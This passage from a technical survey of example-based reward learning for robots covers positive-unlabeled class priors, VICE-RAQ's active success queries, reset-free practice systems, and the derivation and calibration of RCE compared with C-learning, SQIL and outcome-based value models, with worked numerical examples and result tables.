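Each fixed prior is correct at only one point in training. Before that point, the classifier tends to score failures too high. After it, the score of real successes falls, as it does in VICE. With a prior of 0.3, it falls even further than under ordinary training, where it never drops below 0.5.

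One possible solution is to raise $\eta$ on a schedule. Guo, Xu and colleagues tried this in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* (2020) for image generators, where a similar classifier compares generated images with real photographs. They treat generated images as unlabeled, since some may look real. Their usual schedule raises the prior smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7.

In a test on pictures of cats, Guo and colleagues compared this schedule with a faster one and with fixed priors of 0.3 and 0.5. The faster schedule, which rose in steps from 0.3 to 0.7, had the worst average image quality. A fixed prior of 0.3 was more stable than either schedule. A fixed prior of 0.5 was worst at first and fluctuated a lot, but produced the best images in the end. They attribute its poor start to the small share of realistic images early in training. The comparison is weak support for scheduling, since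 a fixed prior produced the best final images. A schedule also assumes a pace of improvement in advance, and a robot may take much longer than expected to open a drawer for the first time.

Xu and Denil suggest maintaining a running estimate of $\eta$ instead, and researchers have developed several ways to estimate a class prior from positive and unlabeled data. *Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* (2024) starts from the mixture equation, which in the notation used here becomes

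$$\frac{p_B(s)}{p_S(s)} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{p_N(s)}{p_S(s)}$$

where $p_N$ is the frequency of a state among failures. If some success states never occur among failures, the last term is zero there, and the smallest value of the left-hand side is $\pi$. An ordinary classifier reveals this value. In the earlier example it returned 0.77 for successes, and $(1-0.77)/0.77$ is 0.3, the true share. But a network that memorises the success examples will return values close to 1 for them, and the estimate will fall towards zero.

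Estimates of the share of successes in unlabeled data also need updating as that share changes. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, estimate the share of positives in a new unlabeled set when it may differ from the share in the original data. The share can similarly differ between a replay buffer and the agent's latest episodes. If an agent's success rate rises steadily from 0 to 80% and the buffer keeps every episode, the success rate across the whole buffer is 40%, half that of the latest episodes. "Prior shift" normally means that only the proportions change, but a policy's failures also change as it improves, for example from random movements to leaving a drawer a centimetre short of its target.

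The problem largely disappears when the data are fixed. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, apply the same loss to stored robot data, where the share of successes is constant even if unknown. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) reports that its results are not sensitive to $\eta$. It uses a positive-unlabeled classifier mainly to pick out "safe" negatives, then trains a final classifier against those. This may explain the difference from PURL, which turns its classifier's scores into the reward. Changing $\eta$ rescales an ideal classifier's scores but doesn't change which states score lowest.

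### Examples that misrepresent the agent's successes

The correction in the loss uses the user's examples in place of the agent's own successes, and the two may have different distributions. Positive-unlabeled learning usually assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, a condition called "selected completely at random". This assumption is common but doubtful, and *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) is devoted to checking it.

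The tidying robot from earlier violates the condition, because the high shelf appears in 80% of the user's examples but only 10% of the robot's own successes. If tidied objects make up 30% of the robot's buffer, high-shelf successes are 3% of the buffer and low-shelf successes are 27%. Even with the correct prior of 0.3, the loss's bracketed term for the high shelf is $0.03 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = -0.21$, so the uncorrected loss has no minimum.

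A running estimate of the prior makes the problem worse. The smallest ratio of buffer frequency to example frequency is $0.03/0.8$, so the estimated share of successes is 0.0375 instead of 0.3. With that prior, the ideal output is 1 for the high shelf and 0.03 for the low shelf, where the robot has 90% of its successes. Treating visited states as unlabeled therefore still assumes, like other density-ratio methods, that the user and the agent reach success in similar ways.

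*Lambda* (2024), a method for matching records between databases, raises the separate objection that the standard theory assumes the unlabeled data follow the overall data distribution, which is untrue in many applications. A robot's buffer holds data from past policies, and the current policy may visit states that are rare or missing there.

This approach is also vulnerable to incorrect examples. Suppose 10% of the success images mistakenly show a drawer a centimetre short of open, and such drawers make up 3% of the buffer. With $\eta = 0.3$, the ideal output for them is $0.3 \times 0.1/0.03 = 1$, the same as for a complete success. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested a positive-unlabeled version of GAIL on simulated walking and running robots, using a mix of demonstrations from an expert and three worse policies. It performed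 about as well as ordinary GAIL and sometimes worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to treating every demonstration as a positive. Their own method treats the demonstrations as the unlabeled set, and it did better than ordinary GAIL.

Having some known failures would help with several of these problems. Xu and Denil derive a loss that combines success examples, the buffer and a set of definite failures, but leave testing it to future work. A person could also estimate the prior directly by labelling random frames from the buffer. Labelling 100 frames would measure a prior of 30% to within about 9 percentage points, though someone would have to label new frames as the policy improved.

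## Asking a person to label selected states during training

A person who labels random frames from the replay buffer will mostly confirm obvious failures, especially early in training. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* describes VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for "reinforcement learning with active queries"), a method that selects the frames worth labelling. In each query, the user sees one camera image from the robot's recent experience and says whether the task is solved. The researchers also wanted to reduce the large number of success examples that VICE usually needs.

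### How VICE-RAQ works

On a physical robot, training goes as follows:

1. The user supplies 80 images of the finished task and no images of failures.
2. The robot acts with its current policy, and the replay buffer stores every transition.
3. The algorithm trains a VICE classifier with the success images as positives and random states from the buffer as negatives.
4. It improves the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, using the learned log probability of success as the reward.
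5. After every 250 or 500 steps, the user sees the image with the highest score since the last query. If the user answers yes, the image joins the success examples.
6. Training returns to step 2 until the policy stops improving or the time runs out.

The original VICE took its negatives from the current policy's new data, while VICE-RAQ draws them from the whole buffer. Strictly, the algorithm should reweight the older states to match the current policy, but VICE-RAQ omits the weights because earlier adversarial methods had worked without them.

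Using the whole buffer as negatives slows the fading of the reward for real successes. Suppose an open drawer has a density of 0.2 among the success examples, and the robot has spent 40% of the last tenth of training there and no time before that. With the current policy's states as negatives, the log-odds for the open drawer are $\log(0.2/0.4) = -0.69$. With the whole buffer, where the open drawer's density is only 0.04, they are $\log(0.2/0.04) = 1.61$. A newly discovered false success also makes up a small share of the buffer at first, so retraining may take longer to correct it.

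The researchers smooth the reward with the image blending described earlier, a technique called mixup. It combines two training images $s_i$ and $s_j$ and their labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ in a random proportion $\lambda$:

$$\tilde s = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

In mixup, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image has the label 0.7. In simulation, mixup greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt it at pushing a mug.

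### Which states to show

The query rule picks the step $k$ with the highest estimated probability of success among all steps $t$ since the last query:

$$k = \arg\max_t\; \log p(e=1 \mid s_t)$$

Active learning algorithms, which choose the data a person should label, more commonly pick the state whose classification is most uncertain. The researchers found that this didn't work very well. The policy moves towards whatever scores highest, so the classifier must not give high rewards to failures, but it doesn't need to be accurate everywhere.

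Suppose the task is to push a mug onto a coaster. Two images show failures: one in which the arm hides the mug scores 0.99, and one in which the mug touches the edge of the coaster scores 0.5. With $\log D$ as the reward, their rewards are −0.01 and −0.69, so the policy will learn to hide the mug. The highest-score rule would select the image of the hidden mug for the user to label. The uncertainty rule would select the image of the mug at the edge, leaving the more harmful error uncorrected.

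The highest-score rule can miss successful states that score too low. For example, if the success images show a book in only two of a shelf's slots, a book in a third slot may score poorly, and the user is then unlikely to see that image and confirm it as a success.

This argument about false successes applies most directly to RAQ, the version without VICE. RAQ trains its classifier only on labelled states, so a "no" adds a new negative example. VICE-RAQ already counts every visited state as a negative, so only the "yes" answers affect training, by adding successes from the robot's own experience.

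A confirmed image also stays in the buffer, so it appears in both classes. If 20 confirmed images bring the success examples to 100 and the buffer holds 6,200 states, the image makes up 1/100 of the positives and 1/6,200 of the negatives. When training draws equally from the two sets, the odds that a draw of this image came from the positives are 62 to 1, so the ideal classifier output is 0.98. Without the query, the image would appear only as a negative. Each "yes" corrects one of the wrong labels that VICE produces as the policy improves, and the correction may spread to similar images. Unlike positive-unlabeled learning, this doesn't require an estimate of the share of successes in the buffer.

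### Mugs, cloths and books

The researchers first tested VICE-RAQ on three simulated tasks, in which an arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, or lift a tennis ball to a spot 20 cm above the table. Each task had 10 success images. The user labelled one state in every 25,000 for the mug task, one in 10,000 for the door and one in 1,000 for the ball. The researchers compared VICE-RAQ with off-policy VICE without queries, RAQ, a frozen classifier and the true sparse reward, running every method five times.

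VICE solved the pushing task in every run, with or without queries. On the door task, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success, VICE and RAQ each failed in some runs, and the frozen classifier and the sparse reward failed in almost every run. VICE-RAQ also did much better than the other methods at lifting the ball.

The tasks on a physical arm were to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and put a book into any of several open slots on a shelf. The policies took only camera images as input. Each success rate comes from 10 trials.

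| Task | Robot time | Labelled states | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 1.5 h | 25 of 6,200 (0.40%) | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth | 4 h | 50 of 25,000 (0.20%) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book | 3 h | 75 of 19,000 (0.39%) | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The user labelled between one state in 500 and one in 250. The combination did best or tied for best on every task, but it's hard to tell how much each part contributes. RAQ did better than VICE at pushing the mug but worse at shelving the book. Some of these differences may be luck, because the paper doesn't report repeated training runs on the robot, and both methods varied a lot between runs in simulation. Ten trials is also a small sample, since a policy with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

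With only 80 success images and no queries, VICE succeeded fully on the cloth task and partly on the book task, so it doesn't always need thousands of images. The frozen classifier failed completely. HIL-SERL, which also freezes its classifier, later got better results, but it relies on far more data from people.

For the cloth-draping task, the researchers also tried a hand-written reward based on the distance from the gripper to a target position. The arm moved straight to the target and failed to drape the cloth, which requires a curved path. This is a weak test of engineered rewards because the formula does not account for the cloth. In the bookshelf task, the VICE-RAQ policy usually chose the slot nearest to the book's starting position, a behavior that a single goal image could not have specified.

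### Practising without manual resets

In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) note that the earlier robot experiments still relied on people to reset the scene. They ran VICE without resets on a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a target position and angle. When the policy learned from coordinates, the object stayed close to the target during training, but the finished policy did badly from other starting positions because the agent had spent so much time at the goal that it had little experience of getting there.

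Training without resets also took more data. With coordinates, the VICE reward took about 700,000 steps with resets and 1 million without them to reach a set level of performance during training. The true reward took 200,000 steps with resets and 500,000 without. With camera images and no resets, neither reward was enough.

R3L alternates between two policies. One is trained on the VICE reward, and the other is trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The second policy moves the object around, so the first starts from new places. The user supplies 200 success images, which take less than an hour to collect for each task, and then leaves the robot to train unattended.

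A physical robotic hand learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target and to slide beads on a rod to within 2 cm of their targets. It succeeded from nearly all the starting positions tested, while VICE by itself failed from most of them. One task took 5 hours and the other took 17, but the paper's captions are inconsistent about which task took longer.

Random disturbances are less useful when there are many more ways to move an object. In *Dexterous Manipulation from Images*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2022) used a four-fingered hand on a movable arm. With their system, AVAIL, the user divides a task into stages and supplies 300 success images for each. Hanging a hook on a handle has four stages, which are grasping the hook, turning it, hooking it and unhooking it. Unhooking resets the task, so the robot can practise it like any other stage.

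AVAIL trains a VICE classifier and a policy for each stage. The user also labels the images with the stage that should come next, and a separate model learns from these labels which stage to practise. If the robot drops the hook, for example, it can return to grasping.

After 36 hours of unattended practice, the robot hooked the handle about 95% of the time and fitted a hose connector about 80% of the time. It learned to grasp, turn and use a kitchen brush in about 18 hours, with at least 80% success at each stage. These rates are for separate stages, so the success rate for a whole task can be much lower. If four stages each succeed 80% of the time independently, a robot that can't retry will complete all four in 41% of attempts. The object hung from a rope that kept it within reach, because learning to pick it up from anywhere was too difficult.

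The intermediate examples seem essential. When Xu and colleagues merged the stages into one forward task and one reverse task, the robot failed to learn either insertion or hooking, even though they had programmed the reaching movement for the insertion task. Images of intermediate stages show the agent part of how to do the task, so they are closer to a demonstration than ordinary success examples are.

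Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) relied more on demonstrations in *Self-Improving Robots*. For each task, an operator recorded 50 forward demonstrations of doing it and 50 reverse demonstrations of undoing it. The method, MEDAL++, uses the last 20 frames of each forward demonstration as success examples, 1,000 in all. A second classifier takes the earlier forward frames and the ends of the reverse demonstrations as positive examples. It rewards a reset policy for returning to states along the demonstrated route.

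The robot trained for 10 to 30 hours per task. People reset the scene repeatedly in the first half hour and about once an hour after that. The table compares MEDAL++ with a policy that only imitated the forward demonstrations, in 50 trials each.

| Task | Imitation | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube, familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp a cube, new positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
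| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Insert a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

Practice clearly helped, especially from positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. Both the success examples and the demonstrations guided this practice. A quarter of each training batch came from demonstrations, and the policy was still penalized for departing from the operator's actions. In simulation, this use of the demonstrations mattered more with the learned reward than with the true one. Sharma and colleagues suspect this is because the learned reward is noisier.

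In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) used demonstrations only for the reset. An operator spent less than two hours showing a four-fingered hand how to pick up objects, and the robot imitated these demonstrations whenever it dropped something. Turning an object in the hand is hard to demonstrate by remote control, so the user instead supplied 400 success images per task.

REBOOT also fills half of each training batch with data from earlier tasks. The current object's classifier would give almost no reward to images of a different object, so the old data keep the rewards from their own task's classifier. With this data, the hand reached 80% success with a three-pronged object in about 6 hours, compared with more than 10 from scratch. It reached 60% with a T-shaped pipe in 6 hours instead of 13. With a toy football it reached only 30% in 5 hours, though training from scratch took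 at least 16 hours to reach 20%. The shorter times exclude the hours spent collecting the earlier data, so reuse saves time overall only if the other tasks had to be learned anyway.

### The cost in a person's time

If an answer takes five seconds, the 25 to 75 labels in a VICE-RAQ run take two to six minutes of work. But the queries come every two to five minutes for up to four hours, so the user can't leave for long. In the original experiments, someone had to stay and reset the scene anyway, so labelling added little work. With a robot that practises overnight, labelling would be the only reason for a person to be there. None of the four systems that reduce or remove manual resets queries a user for success labels during training.

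A user could instead answer a batch of queries once an hour. In VICE-RAQ, real successes would then stay mislabeled as failures for longer, and in RAQ the policy could pursue a false success for an hour before the user noticed.

Those four systems need more preparation. The table gives rough upper estimates, based on assumed times of 18 seconds per image (the slowest rate consistent with Zhu and colleagues' figure of 200 images in under an hour) and 30 seconds per demonstration (the pace Hu and colleagues report).

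| Method | Preparation per task | Work during training | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE-RAQ | 24 min for 80 images | 25–75 labels and manual resets | 1.5–4 h |
| R3L | 1 h for 200 images | None | 5–17 h |
| AVAIL | 6 h for 1,200 images, plus stage labels | None | 18–36 h |
| MEDAL++ | 50 min for 100 demonstrations | About one reset an hour | 10–30 h |
| REBOOT | 2 h for 400 images, plus up to 2 h of pick-up demonstrations | None | 5–6 h, after earlier tasks |

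By this estimate, AVAIL's images take much longer to prepare than the demonstrations for MEDAL++. Xu and colleagues expect milestone images to take less effort than full demonstrations in many cases. That may be true for a robot hand with 16 joints, but it is less clear for a simple gripper.

The estimates depend heavily on how people collect the images. HIL-SERL's operator records about four images a second while steering the robot, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they cover fewer situations than the same number of separately arranged scenes. HIL-SERL and PAKT finish this labelling before reinforcement learning begins, so nobody has to answer queries while the robot practises.

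## Learning a value function directly from examples

Most of the methods so far train one model to judge whether a state solves the task and another to estimate future reward. RCE (recursive classification of examples) replaces both with a single classifier that takes a state and an action and estimates the chance of future success. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. In his post on the method, Eysenbach argues that dropping the reward model also removes its settings, such as how often to retrain it, and any bugs in its code.

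The transitions in the replay buffer aren't labeled by whether they led to success. To train this classifier, RCE fills in the missing labels with temporal-difference learning, treating the current state as likely to lead to success if the next state is.

### Odds that equal the chance of success

Suppose for a moment that we did have the labels. Let $e_{t+}$ be the event variable at a random future time, with the same discounted delay as in the definition of example-based control. We could then train a classifier $C(s,a)$ with the state-action pairs that led to success as positives and all pairs, including the successful ones, as negatives. Eysenbach and colleagues give the positives a total weight of $p(e_{t+}=1)$, the overall chance of future success, and the negatives a weight of 1. The loss is

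$$p(e_{t+}=1)\;\mathbb{E}_{p(s,a \mid e_{t+}=1)}\big[-\log C(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p(s,a)}\big[-\log(1-C(s,a))\big]$$

With these weights, a pair that leads to success with probability 0.8 counts 0.8 times as a positive and once as a negative. The ideal output is $0.8/1.8 = 0.44$, which corresponds to odds of 0.8. In general, the ideal odds are

$$w(s,a) = \frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = p^\pi(e_{t+}=1 \mid s,a)$$

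Even certain success gives $C = 0.5$, because such a pair counts equally in both classes.

### Deriving a loss the agent can compute

The agent can't use this loss directly because it can't sample from $p(s,a \mid e_{t+}=1)$, the distribution of state-action pairs that led to success. Eysenbach and colleagues rewrite the loss in three steps.

The first step factors the distribution of positives with Bayes' rule:

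$$p(s,a \mid e_{t+}=1)\,p(e_{t+}=1) = p^\pi(e_{t+}=1 \mid s,a)\,p(s,a)$$

Both terms of the loss are now averages over $p(s,a)$, the distribution of state-action pairs in the replay buffer. The unknown weight $p(e_{t+}=1)$ has disappeared, but computing the loss requires the probability of future success for each pair.

The second step splits that chance into success now and success later. The random delay is zero with probability $1-\gamma$, so

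$$p^\pi(e_{t+}=1 \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^\pi(e_{t+}=1 \mid s',a')\big]$$

The success examples take care of the first part. If the user visited states as often as they occur in the buffer, Bayes' rule turns an average over the buffer into an average over the examples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(s,a)}\big[-p(e=1 \mid s)\log C(s,a)\big] = p_U(e=1)\;\mathbb{E}_{p_U(s \mid e=1)}\big[-\log C(s,a)\big]$$

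The third step deals with success later. The classifier's odds at the next state and action, $w'$, are already an estimate of that probability, so they can take its place. The loss becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,p_U(e=1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[-\log C(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}\big[-\gamma w'\log C(s,a) - \log(1-C(s,a))\big]$$

The last two logarithms combine into one cross-entropy with a label between 0 and 1. Writing $\mathrm{CE}(C; y)$ for the cross-entropy between output $C$ and label $y$, the published loss for one success example $s^*$ and one transition is

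$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C(s^*,a^*);\,1\big) + (1+\gamma w')\,\mathrm{CE}\Big(C(s,a);\,\frac{\gamma w'}{1+\gamma w'}\Big)$$

This version leaves out the factor $p_U(e=1)$, although the derivation in the paper's appendix carries it to the last line.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for an episode and add the transitions to the buffer.
2. Draw success examples and sample the missing action for each from the current policy.
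3. Draw transitions from the buffer and sample the next action $a'$ from the current policy.
4. Compute the odds $w'$ at the next state and action.
5. Update the classifier to lower the loss.
6. Update the policy to favour actions with a higher $C(s,a)$, with a small bonus for varied actions.

Eysenbach and colleagues built this on soft actor-critic by replacing the loss for the value function and adjusting a few settings.

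### A chain of three states

In a simple example, state A always leads to B, B leads to G, and G leads back to itself. Only G counts as success, each state has one action, the buffer contains the three states equally often, and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that starts in G always stays there, so the odds in G are 1. The odds are 0.9 in B, one step from G, and 0.81 in A, two steps away.

For each visit to G in the buffer, the success examples contribute a positive weight of $1-\gamma = 0.1$ and the next-step odds contribute 0.9. The negative label contributes 1, so the positive and negative weights balance at $C = 0.5$. State B never occurs among the examples, so its only positive weight is the 0.9 that comes from G.

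That calculation includes the factor $p_U(e=1)$, which is 1/3 here because a third of the states are successes. Without it, the examples contribute 0.3 for each visit to G instead of 0.1. The odds in G then satisfy $w = 0.3 + 0.9w$, which gives $w = 3$ instead of 1, and the odds in the other two states also triple.

| State | Odds as derived | $C$ | Odds with the published loss | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
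| A | 0.81 | 0.448 | 2.43 | 0.708 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.474 | 2.70 | 0.730 |
| G | 1.00 | 0.500 | 3.00 | 0.750 |

Tripling every state's odds doesn't change the ranking of actions, so a policy that always picks the best action behaves the same way, though the tripled odds are no longer probabilities.

### Calibration

Eysenbach and colleagues name poor calibration as a limitation of RCE. The policies work, but the classifier's predictions don't match the real chances of success. They compare this to the known miscalibration of value functions in ordinary reinforcement learning. The missing factor is a separate cause that better training can't remove. If 1% of the buffer is solved, the ideal odds for a state where success is certain and lasting are 100, and $C$ is 0.99. Once half the buffer is solved, the odds for the same state are 2 and $C$ is 0.67. The classifier's output for real successes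 would therefore fall as the policy improved, much as it does in VICE.

In one experiment, the researchers limited the classifier's output to between 0 and 0.5 so that the odds, which represent a probability, could not exceed 1. This made no noticeable difference to performance. In the chain, the limit happens to restore the correct values, because it holds the odds at G to 1, which gives odds of 0.9 at B and 0.81 at A. The limit would work less well if some examples were more reliable than others, because inflated odds could reach it for both a certain success and a doubtful one.

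Network errors can also push estimates too high. No state can be worth more than one in which the task is solved and stays solved, but nothing in a temporal-difference update enforces this. Ablett and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for the value function:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Q - Q_{\max},\,0)^2 + \max(Q_{\min} - Q,\,0)^2\big]$$

$Q_{\max}$ is the average estimated value of the success examples, and $Q_{\min}$ is the value of receiving the lowest possible reward forever. If the examples average 80 and the estimate for a closed drawer is 95, the penalty is $15^2\lambda = 225\lambda$. Because $Q_{\max}$ comes from the examples' estimated values, a constant error in scale wouldn't matter. Ablett and colleagues tested the penalty with a different reward scheme from RCE's, but they note that it can be added to RCE. Their agents also practised simpler tasks, which fill the buffer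 with more varied data. On the simulated tasks with a Panda arm, performance got markedly worse during training without the penalty. The penalty gave no benefit on the simpler tasks taken from the RCE paper.

### What the proofs guarantee

With the factor included, the ideal odds obey a Bellman equation:

$$w(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(s',a')\big]$$

This is the ordinary equation for a value function whose reward is $(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s)$. The agent never computes that reward, but Eysenbach and colleagues prove that RCE's average update has the same effect as an update that uses it.

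RCE therefore converges when it can store a separate value for every state and action, because each sweep through the table multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma$. In the chain, if all odds start at zero, G rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and passes 0.9 after 22 sweeps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, passing 0.9 would take 230 sweeps.

The second guarantee is that if the classifier is ideal for the current policy, a new policy that picks the action with the highest $C$ in every state succeeds at least as often as the old one. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, alternating between fitting the classifier and updating the policy eventually reaches the best policy.

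The proofs assume exact average updates, fixed datasets and a user who visits states as often as they occur in the buffer. If only the last assumption is false, RCE still converges, but to a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. The missing factor is harmless here because it only rescales the reward.

These proofs do not strictly apply to the experiments, which replaced the table with neural networks and kept adding to the buffer. Off-policy temporal-difference learning with neural networks has no general guarantee of convergence, with or without a reward function. The proofs are best read as showing that replacing the reward with examples adds no new obstacle to convergence.

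### Implementation choices

The most important addition was a longer look ahead. With one-step targets, information about success moves back only one step per update, and most of the simulated episodes lasted 151 steps or more. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore averaged the one-step label with a label from ten steps ahead:

$$y = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma w_1}{1+\gamma w_1} + \frac{\gamma^{10} w_{10}}{1+\gamma^{10} w_{10}}\right)$$

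Here $w_1$ and $w_{10}$ are the odds one and ten steps later. This substantially improved pushing and drawer opening and gave a smaller gain in reaching.

The formula leaves out any success during the steps in between, so its values for states close to the goal are too low. In the chain, the correct odds for A are 0.81, but averaging the two labels gives odds of 0.55 even if the estimates for later states are perfect. At $\gamma = 0.99$, which the researchers used in their main experiments, the odds are 0.98 and 0.94, so the error is small.

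Results were indistinguishable for discount factors from 0.95 to 0.998 and worse at 0.9 and 0.999. At 0.9, this may be because a success 100 steps away contributes odds of less than 0.0001, which is hard to tell from zero. At 0.999, the cause may be that the success examples have a weight of only 0.001 in the loss.

In the derivation, the action paired with each success example comes from the average of all the policies that filled the buffer, but RCE samples it from the current policy. To test this shortcut, the researchers trained a separate model to imitate the buffer's actions and sampled from that model instead. Sampling from the current policy worked at least as well.

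Training RCE's classifier to return 0 for known failures, taken from the start of episodes when the task is never solved, left performance about the same on a hammering task and made it worse on a door task. Such labels would help a classifier that judges whether the task is already solved, but they conflict with RCE's, which estimates whether the policy will solve it later. A closed door at the start of an episode should score well if the policy is about to open it.

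Two other choices are harder to reconcile with the theory. Soft actor-critic normally trains two value functions and uses the lower estimate, because value functions tend to overestimate. For one task only, moving an object between bins, the researchers switched to the higher estimate because RCE's predictions were too small, and this substantially improved the result. A user without a reward function would have to watch the robot to find out which version worked better.

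The other choice was to leave the image encoder, the part of the network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, at its random starting weights. This often worked better than training the encoder and made training much faster, so the researchers did it for RCE and every method they compared it with.

RCE learned three image-based tasks, two of which involved only reaching for an object. RCE and every other method in the comparison failed on image-based versions of the harder tasks that RCE had learned from coordinates. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that temporal-difference learning works poorly on inputs as large as images. An untrained encoder may also lose small details, such as whether a lid is fully closed.

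Several other ideas made little difference, including mixup and other forms of regularisation, larger shares of ordinary transitions in each batch, and fresh success examples during training. Rescaling the odds $w'$ to run from 0 to 1 substantially hurt performance.

### C-learning and the prediction of future states

RCE adapts *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020), an earlier method for reaching goals. *C-Learning* starts from a problem with the obvious reward, which is 1 when the agent is exactly at the goal and 0 otherwise. In a continuous and slightly random world, the chance of hitting any exact position is zero, so the correct value function is zero everywhere.

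C-learning estimates a density ratio instead. Its classifier takes a state, an action and a possible future state $g$. It predicts whether $g$ came from the agent's future after that action or was a random state from the data. The ideal odds are

$$\frac{C(s,a,g)}{1-C(s,a,g)} = \frac{p^\pi(s_{t+}=g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

These odds measure how much more likely the agent is to end up at $g$ than a random draw from the data is, and they can be far above 1. The loss has the same form as RCE's, except that the sure positive is the next state in each transition instead of a success example. Random states serve as negatives with weight 1 and as positives with weight $\gamma w'$. The agent needs no success examples during training, because every state it reaches can serve as a practice goal. A user chooses a particular goal afterwards.

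Both methods discount the odds rather than the classifier's output, and a comparison with ordinary Q-learning shows why. Goal-reaching methods based on Q-learning often relabel old transitions with new goals and use $\gamma$ times the next prediction as the target. If the next prediction is 0.75 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 0.675. C-learning converts 0.75 into odds of 3, discounts them to 2.7 and converts back to 0.73. The researchers predicted that Q-learning would therefore underestimate the density of future states. In their test, its predicted densities consistently added up to less than 1, while C-learning's added up to 1.

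The C-learning paper also derives how often Q-learning should pick a random state as the practice goal instead of the next state. This ratio, $(1+\gamma)/2$, is 99.5% at $\gamma = 0.99$ and was close to the best ratio in experiments. C-learning has no such ratio to tune. It matched the best earlier methods on simple control tasks and beat them on simulated arm tasks.

C-learning doesn't transfer well to sets of success examples. When Eysenbach and colleagues modified it to use such sets, it reached a return of about 0.07 on a pushing task, compared with 0.2 for RCE. They call these experiments initial and don't explain the gap. This may be because C-learning has to predict arrival at every possible state, while RCE only has to predict a single event.

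### SQIL and fixed labels of 1 and 0

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) also drops the reward model, but its goal is to imitate demonstrations. It gives every transition in a demonstration a reward of 1 and every transition the agent collects a reward of 0. A standard off-policy algorithm then trains the agent on batches drawn half from each source. The agent doesn't have to reach a demonstrated state to learn that it is valuable, because it replays the demonstrations from the start of training.

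As the agent improves, its own good transitions enter the buffer with a reward of 0, so the average reward for expert behaviour falls, though the even split keeps it from falling below one half. Reddy and colleagues recommend ending training once the loss levels off. They show that SQIL is closely related to copying the expert's actions with a penalty on large implied rewards. The penalty depends on how states follow one another, so the agent learns to return to demonstrated states after drifting away.

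Success examples lack the actions and next states that SQIL needs. Ablett and colleagues take the actions from the current policy and assume that a solved state leads back to itself. The average reward for a state is then $q/(q+p)$, where $q$ is its frequency among the examples and $p$ is its frequency in the buffer. The reward implied by RCE's published loss is proportional to $q/p$.

The two rewards rank states in the same order but differ in strength. In the earlier lid example, with method A making up 90% of the buffer, B's reward is 1.8 times A's under RCE and 1.3 times A's under SQIL. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a lid that stays latched, an RCE agent would accept up to five extra steps to use B, while a SQIL agent would accept only two.

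This compression helps when the frequencies are misleading. For the tidying robot, it cuts the high shelf's undeserved advantage from a factor of 36 to about 5.

Evidence on whether RCE or SQIL works better is mixed. RCE did better in its own paper's tests, but SQIL was tested there without ten-step returns, which had substantially improved RCE on two tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Ablett and colleagues later found that SQIL significantly outperformed RCE and built their own method on SQIL.

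### Learning success probabilities from final outcomes

Developers of generalist robot policies, which follow instructions across many tasks, often record whether each attempt succeeded. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* uses these labels to train eVTA0, a vision-language model that estimates the chance of eventual success from recent camera images and a description of the task. Its training target is

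$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ or } 0, \text{ the recorded outcome} & \text{at the last step} \\ \hat p_{t+1}, \text{ the model's estimate one step later} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is the squared difference between $y_t$ and the model's current estimate. As in RCE, later predictions supply the labels for earlier steps. The justification is that the average of the next step's success probability, over everything that might happen, equals the current one.

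*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot policy that also learns from outcome labels but takes time into account. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for success and a large negative constant for failure. For successful attempts, the value function therefore predicts minus the number of steps remaining.

Applied to the three-state chain with $\gamma = 0.9$, each method learns a different quantity. (C-learning has G as its goal, and SQIL has G as its only success example.)

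| Quantity | Source of the positive signal | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCE odds, as derived | Success examples | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| C-learning odds | Next states in the data | 2.70 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| SQIL value | Fixed reward of 1 for examples | 6.08 | 6.75 | 7.50 |
| eVTA0 probability | Outcome label for each attempt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
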